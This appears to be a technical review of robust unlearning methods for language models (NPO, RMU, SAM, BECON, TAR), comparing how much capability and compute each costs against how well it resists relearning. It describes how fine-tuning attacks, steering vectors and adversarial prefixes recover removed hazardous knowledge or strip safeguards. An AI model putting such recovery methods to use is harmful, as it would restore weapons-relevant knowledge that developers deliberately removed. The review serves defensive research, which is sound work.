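# What perturbation-robust unlearning costs in capability and compute

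## Robust unlearning and the four things it can cost

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. A developer might want a language model to lose a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted novel. In AI safety, the usual target is knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Training a new model on data without that material would be cleaner, but this is too expensive for a large language model, and nobody can reliably find every relevant passage in a web-sized corpus. Developers therefore fine-tune the finished model until it stops revealing the knowledge. Most models treated this way recover it after a small change to their weights or internal activations. Perturbation-robust unlearning tries to prevent that recovery, but it weakens the model's remaining abilities and takes more computation.

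### The objective and four base methods

Unlearning methods work with two collections of examples. The forget set represents the knowledge that the developer wants gone, and the retain set represents what the model should still be able to do. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the task as one minimisation over the model's weights θ:

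forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss is often just the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The number λ, zero or larger, sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. A higher λ protects the rest of the model but tends to leave more of the target behind. The size of λ means little outside the method it is used in. Fan and colleagues searched between 1 and 2.5 for NPO and between 800 and 1,600 for RMU, whose losses measure distances between activations instead of prediction errors. Both methods are described below.

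**Gradient difference (GradDiff)** trains a model to increase its prediction error on forget examples and reduce it on retain examples. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the model can keep getting worse on the forget examples indefinitely. Using a toy classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an example's gradient stays constant even after the model has forgotten it. When they ran gradient ascent on the forget examples without a retain term, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. GradDiff's retain term partly remedies this, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, still describe the gradient-ascent family as unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities.

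**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but the update weakens as the model forgets. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO forget loss is (2/β) times the average of log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting. Since r cannot fall below zero, neither can the loss. For each answer, the NPO update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets. With β = 1, it is about 0.18 for an answer that has become ten times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods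 already struggled to forget a tenth.

**Maximum entropy (MaxEnt)** unlearning trains the model towards a definite target on forget text, a uniform distribution in which every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is equally likely, while training it normally on retain text. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each token (*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, 2026). Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed the method in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). They objected to the older goal of imitating a model that never saw the forget set because nobody can predict how such a model would behave. When they built a stand-in for one, another language model judged that it made up plausible answers to 74% of the forget-set questions.

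**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, rather than on outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pushing the activations for forget text towards a random direction while keeping those for retain text close to their original values. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). One version of that work, which calls the method CUT, computes the direction from the difference between prompts that describe a novice and an expert. CUT applies its loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which keeps memory use low.

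### Suppression, removal and the size of a perturbation

The losses above depend on outputs, or on activations at a single layer, so a model that no longer contains the knowledge can reach the same low loss as one in which the knowledge remains but does not reach the output. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call the second case behavioural suppression and reserve "true forgetting" for equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They place weakened internal representations between the two. None of the method families in their survey reached true forgetting.

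*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates suppression in a toy network. Training the network's other outputs was enough to suppress one feature, but a useful signal was still present, hidden by the threshold of a unit that outputs zero until its input is large enough. Restoring a single threshold value from an earlier checkpoint partly exposed the signal. The paper does not claim that language models unlearn this way.

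In real language models, the evidence that unlearned knowledge remains in the model is indirect but fairly strong. Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They measured unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy on a test of the removed knowledge, so a higher score means more was forgotten. After unlearning, the score was 0.74. One pass of fine-tuning on 20 forget examples lowered it to 0.57, and 60 examples lowered it to 0.37. The original model's accuracy, as measured by Li and colleagues, corresponds to a score of about 0.35, so 60 examples undid nearly all of the unlearning. Sixty short passages are very unlikely to have retaught the model a whole field, so they probably restored access to knowledge it still had.

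Changing the activations can do something similar without changing the weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) computed a steering vector, a fixed direction to add to a layer's activations while the model runs. It used data that excluded the forgotten facts, so the vector could not have supplied those facts itself. At the best strength, adding the vector in the middle and later layers recovered over half of the lost performance on the English forget set. Random noise recovered much less.

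Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on models unlearned with CUT, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that the method does more than hide information. Fan and colleagues' tests of RMU cast doubt on that interpretation, because unlearning effectiveness fell from 0.66 to 0.39 after one pass of fine-tuning on 20 examples. A linear probe detects only linearly encoded information, while fine-tuning can also recover information encoded in other ways. Good outputs don't prove that the information is gone either, since Lee and colleagues found that even a model trained to match the outputs of an ideal model, one never exposed to the information, relearns it quickly.

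*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) offers a way to measure what remains after a model loses a skill. In small chess models, those that had never had a skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to acquire it than those that had lost it. Models that had unlearned how to handle a king in check regained most of that competence within 12 steps of training on data without such positions, while models that had never learned it barely improved. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), by contrast, found that fifty steps of training on other material did not restore a single memorised secret, although training on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps. The difference may arise because a broad skill shares more mechanisms with the rest of a model than one string does, but neither experiment tested this.

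Robustness needs a size attached. Fan and colleagues define it through the worst case. Let δ be any change to the weights, let its length be the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let ρ be the largest length allowed. The robust version of the objective is then:

(largest value of the forget loss at θ + δ, over every δ no longer than ρ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

A model is robust at size ρ if its forgetting survives every weight change of size ρ or less. The same definition applies to activation perturbations, with δ added to a layer's activations. The retain term uses the unchanged weights, so nothing in the objective protects the model's other abilities after an attack. The contrast between noise and steering suggests that random changes are an easier test than worst-case changes of the same size. *SoK* (2026) found that, in image classifiers trained on deliberately unlearnable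 data, recovery on small datasets grew substantially with the radius of the weight change.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model to relearn removed knowledge has a budget of examples, training steps and hyperparameter search, and controls how far the weights move only indirectly, through how that budget is used. "Robust at ρ = 0.01" and "robust to 20 examples" are therefore separate claims, and relating them requires measuring how far the attack moved the weights.

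### Two tests and a correction for guessing

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two multiple-choice tests. One is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues had specialists write them at a cost of more than $200,000. The biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions by the count in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge so that the test does not spread the dangerous knowledge itself. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues compared scores on it with scores on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Accuracy was similar on the two sets, both before and after unlearning. They also note that a low score suggests a model lacks what a malicious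 user would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces of knowledge.

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is the standard measure of general capability. It tests 57 subjects from the humanities to the sciences, with at least 100 questions in each; *SafeTuneBed* (2025) puts the total at about 14,000. The 2020 paper reports that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% and estimates that experts would score about 90%. Papers still pair WMDP with MMLU, for example *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

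Both tests offer four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. An MMLU score of 30% after unlearning is close to a total loss, even if the original scored only 60%. The chance-corrected share of capability kept allows for this:

(score after − 0.25) / (score before − 0.25)

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to k = (score − 0.25)/0.75, and dividing k after unlearning by k before gives the formula. If a model's score fell from 65% to 45%, for example, the plain ratio would be 69%, but the corrected share would be 0.20/0.40, or 50%. The assumption is crude, since a model with partial knowledge can rule out two options and guess between the others, but the corrected share is far less misleading than the raw percentage.

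### The four costs

**General capability** is performance on tasks unrelated to the forget set, usually measured by MMLU accuracy. Li and colleagues' CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 57.0%, so the model kept 96% of its above-chance accuracy, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU, keeping 92% of its above-chance accuracy.

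**Fluency** is how coherent and natural the model's free text is. In the usual multiple-choice scoring, the model writes nothing, and the evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D gets the highest probability. A model can therefore keep much of its score after it has lost the ability to write. LLMU, an older unlearning method that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, left Zephyr-7B with 45.2% on MMLU, a corrected share of 60%. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversation from 1 to 10, Zephyr's score fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Free text can also be degraded even when it contains the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues show an unlearned model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then repeats one word over and over, and still gets a perfect score on a common measure of overlap with the right answer.

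**Neighbouring knowledge** is benign knowledge close to the removed topic, such as the microbiology a nurse needs. CUT kept Zephyr-7B's scores in college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered them in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest to its targets. This was partly because the retain set was WikiText, a collection of general encyclopaedia text, which gave CUT no examples of the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology. Li and colleagues chose WikiText because CUT worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set, since closely related text risked teaching the removed knowledge back.

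**Compute** covers the training that produces the unlearned model and the search for good settings. The base methods need little training. For example, Fan and colleagues used 125 steps for NPO and GradDiff and 150 for RMU. Robust methods add anywhere from one extra gradient calculation per step to a partial retraining of the model.

### The tradeoff frontier

Nobody can rank robust methods on a single number, because a model that forgets everything under any attack may also be useless. The usual comparison puts robustness on one axis and retained capability on the other. The tradeoff frontier is the set of models for which no other model is better on both. Consider three invented models, all made from an original that scores 60% on MMLU:

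| Model | Unlearning effectiveness after the same attack | MMLU | Chance-corrected share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 46% | 60% |
| B | 0.55 | 58% | 94% |
| C | 0.50 | 53% | 80% |

Model B resists the attack better than C and keeps more capability, so B dominates C on these two measures. A is more robust than B but less capable, so both lie on the frontier. The choice between them depends on how much capability the extra robustness is worth, and A may well be better for a model with dangerous knowledge.

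C would be back in contention if it took a tenth of the compute or left the model writing much better prose. Careless tuning can also make a method look dominated when it is not, because each method's results trace out a curve as its settings vary.

### Base cost and added cost

A robust method usually builds on a base unlearning method, so the total capability loss has two parts. The base loss is the gap between the original model and the ordinary unlearned model, and the added loss is the gap between the ordinary unlearned model and the robust one. Many papers report only the added loss. Fan and colleagues add sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against worst-case weight changes, to NPO and conclude that the extra robustness leaves utility largely unchanged. Their WMDP results don't include an MMLU score for the original model, but Li and colleagues' 58.5% for the same model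 can be used instead. Fan and colleagues do report the original model's score on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and the Harry Potter books. That score measures knowledge of the retain set and, unlike MMLU, has no 25% floor.

| Test of retained ability | Original | NPO | NPO + SAM | Base cost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, after WMDP unlearning | 58.5 | 44 | 42 | 14.5 | 2 |
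| MUSE News, retain set | 54.3 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 12.7 | −1.0 |
| MUSE Books, retain set | 67.0 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 32.3 | −0.8 |

Fan and colleagues' conclusion holds up reasonably well for the capability lost by adding SAM to NPO. On MUSE, adding SAM slightly reduces the loss. But NPO alone removed almost half of the retained score on the Books test. On MMLU, adding SAM lowers the score by two more points, which is a larger loss than it looks. After correcting for chance, NPO keeps about 57% of the original capability and NPO with SAM about 51%. These percentages rely on an original score from another paper, which carries some risk because test protocols differ between papers. It is mildly reassuring that Fan and colleagues' RMU model scores 57% on MMLU, the same as Li and colleagues' CUT model.

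RMU does less damage than NPO, keeping about 96% of Zephyr-7B's capability by the same arithmetic, but it is less robust even with SAM added. After the 20-example attack, the unlearning effectiveness of RMU with SAM was only 0.42, against 0.70 for NPO with SAM. In these experiments, developers could get the more robust model only by accepting NPO's damage, so their total capability loss was closer to 16 points of MMLU than to two.

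## Smoothing the loss around the unlearned weights

The robust objective depends on the worst weight change within a distance ρ, which nobody can find exactly in a model with seven billion weights. Fan and colleagues approximate it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method originally developed to help ordinary models generalise to new data. SAM estimates the worst change using one extra gradient calculation per training step.

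### One step of SAM

Over a short distance, a loss changes almost in a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights θ. For a small shift δ,

forget loss(θ + δ) ≈ forget loss(θ) + δ · g

The dot product δ · g is largest when δ points in the direction of g, so the worst shift of length ρ is approximately

δ = ρ × g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A low forget loss means that the model has forgotten, so a shift along g takes the model a little way back towards remembering.

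Each training step computes the forget gradient g, shifts the weights by δ, computes the forget gradient again at the shifted weights, and then undoes the shift. The update combines this second forget gradient with λ times the retain gradient, which is computed at the unshifted weights.

Substituting δ into the first formula gives forget loss(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM looks for weights where the forget loss is low and flat. An attacker who fine-tunes on forget examples has to raise this loss, and each step raises it less where it is flat. Fan and colleagues plotted the model's prediction error on the forget set along two random directions around the unlearned weights. The surface changed sharply near the centre with NPO alone and was much smoother when SAM was added.

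But the guarantee is very local. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, or about 0.0000001 per weight when spread over seven billion weights. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first update. At a learning rate of 0.00001, that update has a length of about 0.8, or eighty times ρ. SAM therefore protects against relearning only if the flat region extends far beyond ρ, which the formula does not guarantee.

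### Variants and their compute

Fan and colleagues also tried four relatives of SAM:

- Random smoothing shifts the weights by random noise and averages the forget loss over several draws.
- The gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the forget loss directly.
- The curvature penalty grows with the change in the forget gradient over a short move along g.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of several copies of the model, saved every five steps from step 100 onwards.

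These compute figures are gradient counts based on the published algorithm, not measured running times, and they assume that forget and retain batches are the same size. The base method, NPO, needs two gradients per step, one for each loss. SAM needs three, which is 50% more. Random smoothing with three noise samples needs four, three for the forget loss and one for the retain loss. Over 125 steps, that makes 250 gradients for NPO, 375 for SAM and 500 for random smoothing. Weight averaging adds no gradients to the run whose weights it averages.

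Even 500 gradients is very little compute for a language model. Tuning can easily take more compute than the method itself. With the other settings fixed, trying three values of ρ takes three SAM runs, or about 4.5 times the compute of one NPO run.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

The table gives results for biosecurity unlearning. Before the attack, every model scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on unlearning effectiveness, about what guessing would produce. The share of capability kept is the share of the original MMLU score that the model retained, corrected for chance.

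| Method | Gradients per step | MMLU | Capability kept | Effectiveness after one pass on 60 examples | Effectiveness after three passes on 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2 | 44% | 57% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO + SAM | 3 | 42% | 51% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO + random smoothing | 4 | 41% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | more than 3 | 43% | 54% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | about 3 | 45% | 60% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
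| NPO + weight averaging | 2 | 46% | 63% | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The count for weight averaging is based on averaging a plain NPO run, as the label suggests. In the paper's formal definition, the method averages a SAM run instead, which would make the count three.

SAM gives the most protection overall. Random smoothing takes more compute than SAM, keeps less capability and never resists relearning better, probably because a random direction rarely points towards the lost knowledge. Weight averaging is a good option at small attack budgets, since it beats plain NPO on both capability and robustness without computing extra gradients. After two relearning passes on 20 examples it scored 0.61, almost level with SAM's 0.63, but after a third it fell to 0.43 while SAM scored 0.59.

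Relearning still reverses much of SAM's unlearning. On unlearning effectiveness, a model that guesses scores 0.75 and the original Zephyr scores about 0.36. Measured against that gap, three passes over 20 examples restored about 41% of the SAM model's lost above-chance accuracy, and one pass over 60 examples restored about 78%. Plain NPO lost practically all of its unlearning in both cases.

The gradient penalty gives exactly the SAM update if the gradient of ρ‖g‖ is computed from the difference between two forget gradients taken a distance ρ apart. The gap between 0.43 and 0.59 therefore comes from implementation or tuning. Tuning seems more likely, because Fan and colleagues searched penalty weights between 1 and 10 but SAM radii between 0.001 and 0.1.

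### Most of the loss comes from NPO

Li and colleagues' MMLU score of 58.5% for the original Zephyr is close to the score in two other papers. *CALIBURN* (2026) lists 58.1%, along with 63.7% on WMDP-Bio, and *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also uses 58.1%, taken from a published model release. With either score as the baseline, NPO alone loses almost nine tenths as many MMLU points as NPO with SAM.

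The capability lost to NPO, however, depends on how far the developer pushes the forgetting. The next table compares NPO runs on Zephyr from three papers, with the same correction for guessing applied to scores on the removed knowledge and on MMLU.

| NPO run | Topic removed | Topic knowledge left | MMLU | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBURN*, one epoch | Cybersecurity | 80% | 56.8% | 96% |
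| *CALIBURN*, three epochs | Cybersecurity | 63% | 55.3% | 92% |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | Cybersecurity | 43% | 53.1% | 85% |
| Fan and colleagues | Biosecurity | 3% | 44% | 57% |

The topics differ, so these results don't form a clean curve, but removing half of a topic plausibly does little damage to capability, while removing the last part does much more. NPO can look harmless if unlearning stops early, or ruinous if the settings are poor.

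In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), running NPO at a toolkit's default settings lowered a model's MMLU score from 57.7% to 23.3%, which is below chance. RMU lowered it to 23.0% in the same comparison, although two other papers measured about 57% after RMU. That discrepancy suggests that the similar damage across the baselines came from the setup, so the 23.3% is poor evidence of how much NPO has to reduce capability.

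SAM behaves differently on other base methods:

| Base method | MMLU without SAM | MMLU with SAM | Effectiveness after three passes, without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 42% | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 43% | 46% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 57% | 57% | 0.36 | 0.41 |

GradDiff with SAM deserves more attention than it gets. It keeps four more points of MMLU than NPO with SAM, and its effectiveness after three passes is only 0.06 lower. It also matches or beats the curvature penalty and weight averaging in the earlier table on both measures. The tradeoff frontier for this attack therefore consists of RMU with SAM, GradDiff with SAM and NPO with SAM.

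RMU keeps nearly all of Zephyr's capability, but SAM hardly improves its robustness. After three passes, the attack had restored about 84% of the accuracy that RMU with SAM had removed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model, while an attacker can change every layer. They tested this by widening SAM's shift from layers 5–7 to layers 1–7 while still unlearning only in layers 5–7. Robustness improved as the shift covered more layers. This supports their explanation, but the experiment stops at layer 7, so it doesn't show how much robustness RMU would gain, or how much capability it would lose, from a shift across the whole model.

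### The radius sweep

In SAM, a larger ρ is meant to give more protection. Fan and colleagues varied ρ on MUSE Books, which tests unlearning of the Harry Potter books. The two relearning scores measure how much of the books' exact text and how much knowledge of their content returned after fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| Model | Retained knowledge | Verbatim text after relearning | Book knowledge after relearning |
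|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.0 | 99.6 (no attack) | 58.3 (no attack) |
| NPO | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| NPO + SAM, ρ = 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| NPO + SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| NPO + SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

At 0.001, SAM has almost no benefit. At 0.01, it clearly improves robustness without reducing retained knowledge. At 0.1, the retained score falls by another 11 points, to 36% of the original, and the extra robustness is small and mixed, with verbatim recovery dropping a little further but recovered book knowledge rising slightly.

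Before the relearning attack, the model trained at 0.1 scored zero on both forget tests, as did the other models, but it lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep. These results don't fit Fan and colleagues' explanation for the poor result at 0.1, which is that large perturbations stop the model from forgetting effectively.

The benefit also varies between tasks. On MUSE News, the model unlearned with plain NPO recovered 97% of the original model's verbatim score after relearning, and the model unlearned with NPO and SAM recovered 88%.

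### Does the robustness come free?

Fan and colleagues write that smoothing improves robustness without reducing utility. This is mostly right if it means that smoothing, at a well-chosen radius, removes little utility beyond what the base method already does. In their seven Zephyr comparisons between a base method and its smoothed version, MMLU fell in three, rose in three and stayed level in one, and no change exceeded three points. They averaged the attacks over five random draws of relearning examples but reported no spread between separate unlearning runs, so a difference of two points in either direction could easily be due to tuning or chance.

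The claim fails outside that range. At ρ = 0.1 the capability loss is large, and a developer who wants protection against a stronger attacker may be tempted to raise ρ. The claim also leaves out the 14-point drop that NPO had already caused.

A model can evidently still predict encyclopaedia text well after losing much of its knowledge, so similar loss on such text is weaker evidence of retained capability than it looks. Fan and colleagues plotted the loss on their retain set, WikiText, around the original and unlearned models. They found the plots very similar and inferred that unlearning had little impact on retained performance. But the same NPO model had lost about 43% of its above-chance MMLU accuracy.

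The NPO model with SAM answered a multiple-choice biology question about virulence factors with "n n n n n", and the plain NPO model produced a few punctuation marks. These samples show that this kind of unlearning replaces an answer with noise, where a refusal would be more useful. They don't show that the model writes badly on other subjects, because the developer wanted it to fail these questions. MMLU can't show how far the noise spreads either, because it only checks which answer letter the model picks.

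The noise also complicates a second benefit, resistance to prompts that elicit the forgotten answers. Fan and colleagues tested this by putting an automatically generated prefix before the test questions. Plain NPO lost much of its unlearning effectiveness, while NPO with SAM or random smoothing lost none. They traced the difference to the first few tokens of a reply, which smoothing had changed much more than plain NPO had. That explanation is sensible, but a model that answers "n n n n n" with or without the prefix resists the attack by giving no usable answer in either case.

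Work on image classifiers gives some theoretical reason to expect that smoothing does little additional damage to capability. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) analysed a small two-layer network trained with gradient descent on retain examples and gradient ascent on forget examples. They proved that SAM can preserve the retained knowledge with a smaller retain weight than ordinary gradient descent needs. Experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet supported this.

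The result does not carry over directly, because Tang and Khanna apply SAM to the combined loss, while Fan and colleagues apply it to the forget loss alone to flatten it. Tang and Khanna got their best results by making the loss flat on retain data and deliberately sharp on forget data. They wanted to erase the influence of particular training images, and they checked this with attacks that try to tell whether an image was in the training set. A sharp forget loss may suit that goal but be the wrong choice for resisting relearning. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to flatten the loss and make the removal of hallucinations from image-and-text models withstand relearning.

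### BECON and the plateau

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) extends the flatness idea with a method called BECON, which adds two terms to the unlearning loss.

The plateau term penalises how much the attacker's loss falls after one small step in the direction the attacker would take. For a step of length ρ, that fall is approximately ρ times the length of the attacker's gradient. The term therefore works much like the gradient penalty, but acts on the attacker's loss instead of the NPO loss. Examples whose loss changes most under the step get the most weight.

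The other term raises the condition number κ, the largest curvature of the attacker's loss divided by the smallest. Gradient descent can make slow progress on a surface that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Under a standard bound for a bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the best weights shrinks at least by a factor of (1 − 1/κ) per step. With κ = 1,000, up to 90% of it could remain after 100 steps, though the attacker may approach the best weights much faster. Nguyen and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the remaining loss, which rises when κ is large and the gradients are small, and they argue for using both terms on that basis. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and full-batch gradient descent, and neither assumption holds when fine-tuning a language model.

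Computing those curvatures for a whole language model is infeasible, so BECON estimates them from the squared lengths of gradients computed on parts of each batch. In the Zephyr experiment, each batch had four examples, split into two pairs. The "largest" and "smallest" curvatures were the values for these two pairs, so the estimates were very rough.

According to the published algorithm, each step of NPO with BECON needs about six batch-sized gradients, three times as many as NPO alone. Nguyen and colleagues give running times only for a different task, training Llama-2-7B to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. BECON took 5.7 hours on that task, compared with 2.6 and 2.7 hours for two rival defences, but its peak memory use was lower, at 60 GB compared with 87 and 78 GB.

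For unlearning, they used the same model and biosecurity test as Fan and colleagues:

| Attack | NPO, Fan and colleagues | NPO + SAM, Fan and colleagues | NPO, Nguyen and colleagues | NPO + BECON, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 60 examples | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

With 60 examples, the attack restored only about 28% of the above-chance accuracy that unlearning had removed from the BECON model. That is far better than the 78% it restored to the SAM model, and the NPO baselines matched BECON's result.

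After three passes the baselines do not match, and the published settings don't fully explain why. Fan and colleagues used 20 examples for this test, while Nguyen and colleagues don't state their number, so a smaller or gentler attack is the simplest explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their NPO model for 250 steps instead of 125, which may have made it harder to restore. The agreement at 60 examples doesn't rule that out, since 0.37 is already so close to the original model's 0.36 that a difference could hardly appear. The particular examples the attacker draws could matter too. Whatever the cause, comparing BECON's 0.74 with SAM's 0.59 overstates BECON's advantage, because the attack used to test BECON recovered less even from plain NPO.

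Nguyen and colleagues report no MMLU score for the unlearned Zephyr models, so we don't know how much capability the models lost in exchange for this robustness or where NPO with BECON falls on the tradeoff frontier. A model too damaged to learn anything would also score 0.74 before and after an attack, and only a capability test could distinguish it from a robust one.

In the Llama-2-7B experiment, MMLU fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. Accuracy fell more on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (from 76.3% to 71.7%), and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (from 59.0% to 55.3%). That experiment used much stronger penalties than the Zephyr one, so the added loss of capability on Zephyr may well be smaller, but it would come on top of whatever NPO had already removed.

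In the Llama experiment, larger attack budgets also weakened BECON's protection. The percentage of malicious prompts that drew a harmful reply rose from 1% after five passes of harmful fine-tuning to 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. After 100 passes, all five defences compared were between 52% and 59%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Their relearning test on Zephyr stopped at three passes.

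## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

SAM protects a small region around the unlearned weights, and a relearning attack soon leaves that region. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model directly against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures below come from the paper's 2025 conference version, which corrected errors in the first release.

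### How TAR works

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard called Random Mapping. On forget text, Random Mapping turns each token's activation vector in every layer towards a random direction fixed for that token. On retain text, it applies the ordinary training loss. Fine-tuning reverses Random Mapping almost as easily as it reverses RMU, so TAR adds a second stage to harden the model against fine-tuning.

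The second stage has 750 outer steps, and each one works as follows:

1. TAR copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along this attack, it gives the copy a batch of forget text that the attack does not train on and computes the gradient that would make the copy's predictions more uncertain.
3. It computes the gradient of the retain loss at θ, the weights before the attack.
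4. It discards the copy and updates θ with a weighted sum of the two kinds of gradient.

For biosecurity, TAR draws on six attacks, made from three mixtures of training text at two learning rates each. The whole objective is:

λ_TR × (average tamper-resistance loss at attack(θ), over the simulated attacks) + λ_retain × retain loss(θ)

SAM trains against the worst weight change of a fixed length, while TAR averages over the much larger changes that fine-tuning produces. At TAR's lower learning rate, the first update alone is about 180 times as long as the radius that Fan and colleagues set for SAM.

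Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require tracking how all 64 updates depend on the starting weights. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to θ. This shortcut is common in meta-learning, where it is used to find starting weights that perform well after further training, while TAR uses it to find ones that make further training go badly.

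The tamper-resistance loss is negative entropy, so it pushes the attacked copy towards the uniform predictions that MaxEnt unlearning also aims for. Tamirisa and colleagues compared this with a loss that raises the attacker's prediction error. The model trained on that loss learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. With the entropy loss, the attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

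The retain loss combines prediction error on retain text with the squared distance between the model's activations and those of a reference model. The published algorithm uses the original model as the reference, while the accompanying equation uses the model after Random Mapping. The choice affects how much capability the model loses, because matching the original model's activations would help restore what Random Mapping damaged.

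### What the robustness costs

The MMLU scores below leave out the subjects closest to each removed topic, so they don't measure damage to related knowledge. The last two columns give accuracy on the removed topic, averaged over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other topics.

| Topic removed | MMLU, original | MMLU, TAR | Capability kept | WMDP, original | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, RMU after attacks |
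|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 73% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 83% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR lowered MMLU by 10.6 points on average, while RMU kept at least 96% of the original model's capability on all three topics. But TAR was much more robust. After the biosecurity attacks, it had regained an average of 22% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 88% for RMU.

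A second set of results separates the two stages for biosecurity:

| Training | MMLU | Capability kept | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 82% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 89% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 89% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, λ_TR = 4 (the main model) | 54.7% | 70% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

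The Random Mapping stage alone accounts for 7.6 of the 12.6 MMLU points that the main model lost, but it adds little robustness. Nearly all the robustness comes from the simulated attacks, which on their own lower MMLU by 4.8 points.

The row with λ_TR = 1 looks like the better tradeoff for most purposes. It keeps 19 percentage points more of the original capability than the main model, but the average attack recovers about 10 percentage points more of the removed knowledge. It also scores higher on MMLU than Random Mapping alone, so at this setting the retain term restored some of the capability lost in the first stage. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the stronger setting, so their headline capability loss reflects how they chose to trade capability against robustness.

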